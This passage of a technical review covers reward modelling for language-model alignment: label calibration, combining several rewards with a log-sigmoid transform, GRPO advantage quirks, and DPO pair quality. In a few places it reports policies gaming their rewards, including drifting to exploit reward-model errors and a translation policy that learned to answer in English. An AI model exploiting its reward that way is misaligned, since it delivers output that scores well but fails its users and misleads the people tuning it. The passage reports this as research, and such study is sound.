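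Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence in an answer's quality level and how often it is right. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the error was 26.7% before training, 10.6% after training on preferences, and 5.2% after training on both preferences and quality labels.

The labels had mixed effects on how accurately the model ranked answers. Accuracy rose from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark of problems with checkable answers, but fell from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench. The researchers blame noise in the labels, which came from an AI model with light manual correction. With more careful labels for role-play conversations, a smaller model improved on every measure. However, the share of questions where its top-rated answer was good rose only from 54.1% to 55.8%, so better estimates of absolute quality did little to help it find a good answer.

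Checklists give a score a more definite meaning. In *Think Before You Score*, human experts reviewed the checklists of yes-or-no requirements and calibrated the example scores, so the judge learned a standard before training on pairs.

When a program can test whether answers are correct, as in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, the test provides the absolute standard, and comparisons only have to rank answers within the correct and incorrect groups.

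### Combining several rewards

Adding up raw Bradley–Terry scores lets an excellent result on one quality make up for a poor result on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, avoid this by giving each quality a standard, in the form of a reference answer. Subtracting the reference's score removes the prompt's free constant, and the combined reward is

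Σ log σ(r_i(y) − r_i(reference)),

where r_i is the reward model for quality *i*. Each σ term is the probability that judges prefer answer y to the reference on that quality. Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so if the judgements are independent, the total is the logarithm of the chance that the answer passes every test.

The next table adapts an example from the paper.

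| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of beating the reference on helpfulness | 90% | 45% |
| Chance of beating the reference on harmlessness | 90% | 99% |
| Sum of raw scores, relative to the references | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Chance of passing both tests | 81% | 45% |

The two answers have the same raw score, but training on the transformed scores with a KL penalty of strength 1 favours the first answer by a factor of 1.8.

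The transformation also reduces the reward for improving an answer that is already good. Raising the chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes an answer 10 times as likely under raw scores, but only 1.01 times as likely under transformed scores with the same penalty. This happens because log σ is curved, and the reference's score determines where on the curve each answer falls. Subtracting that score without applying log σ would not have this effect, because a constant cancels out of the update.

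For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they used a score that only 15% of the starting policy's answers would beat. That standard stays fixed during training, but it depends on how good the starting policy was.

The experiments used a small version of PaLM 2, trained for 20,000 steps with many strengths of KL penalty. The transformed rewards gave better results at every distance from the starting policy. Policies trained on the sum of raw scores usually did badly on one of the two qualities, and they got worse when they moved far from the starting policy, a sign that they were exploiting the reward models.

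The method treats all qualities alike, so it can't enforce a strict safety limit. An answer with a 99% chance of passing on helpfulness and a 10% chance on harmlessness gets a slightly higher reward than one with a 10% chance on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness. A strict limit requires a separate check that can reject an answer regardless of its reward.

*GDEPO* (2026) proves that subtracting a group mean can also give a correct answer a negative advantage when rewards are combined. Suppose an answer earns 1 point for being correct and up to 1 more for style. Three correct answers earn 2.0, 1.9 and 1.1 in total, and a wrong but stylish one earns 0.9. The mean is 1.475, so the least stylish correct answer gets an advantage of −0.375. With right-or-wrong rewards alone, a correct answer can never fall below the mean.

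### Does quality drift during long training?

Since relative rewards don't fix a level, a policy's absolute quality might drift during long training. The clearest recorded declines come from policies that exploit errors in a reward model. Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on unfamiliar prompts. With one designed to separate quality from length, quality fell during reinforcement learning. Another worked well in reinforcement learning, but when it was used to pick among sampled answers, its picks got worse as the number of samples rose towards 405. With their own model, trained on both comparisons and ratings, quality kept rising in both tests.

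But policies can also exploit judges that score answers separately, and the resulting failures can be severe. In *GRRM*, a translation policy trained with such a judge learned to answer in English.

Garg and colleagues report a decline even though the reward had no obvious flaw. Between the middle and end of GRPO training on code, the share of hard coding problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 87.0% to 81.7%. But on hard mathematics problems, which it hadn't trained on, the share rose from 66.2% to 78.8%. With the pass mark, both shares rose. GRPO still finished slightly ahead on the coding problems, so its decline may only show that it peaked earlier.

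Two studies of Direct Preference Optimization tested whether the quality of the answers in each pair matters when the gap between them stays the same. One of them, *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), trained each of two models separately on 2,000 pairs of good answers and 2,000 pairs of bad ones. Good pairs gave a slightly better win rate with one model, and bad pairs did with the other. But the two answers in each pair had identical scores, so the models could learn little about quality from either set.

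*AIR* (2025) used pairs with real differences, and found that training on pairs of good answers scored 9.35 points higher overall than training on pairs of bad answers, and 17.1 points higher on one reasoning benchmark. The paper suggests that bad pairs add noise, which fits with judges' difficulty in ranking wrong answers. Its training method also uses fixed texts, so a policy trained on bad pairs learns from answers it should avoid. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own answers, which can get better as it improves.
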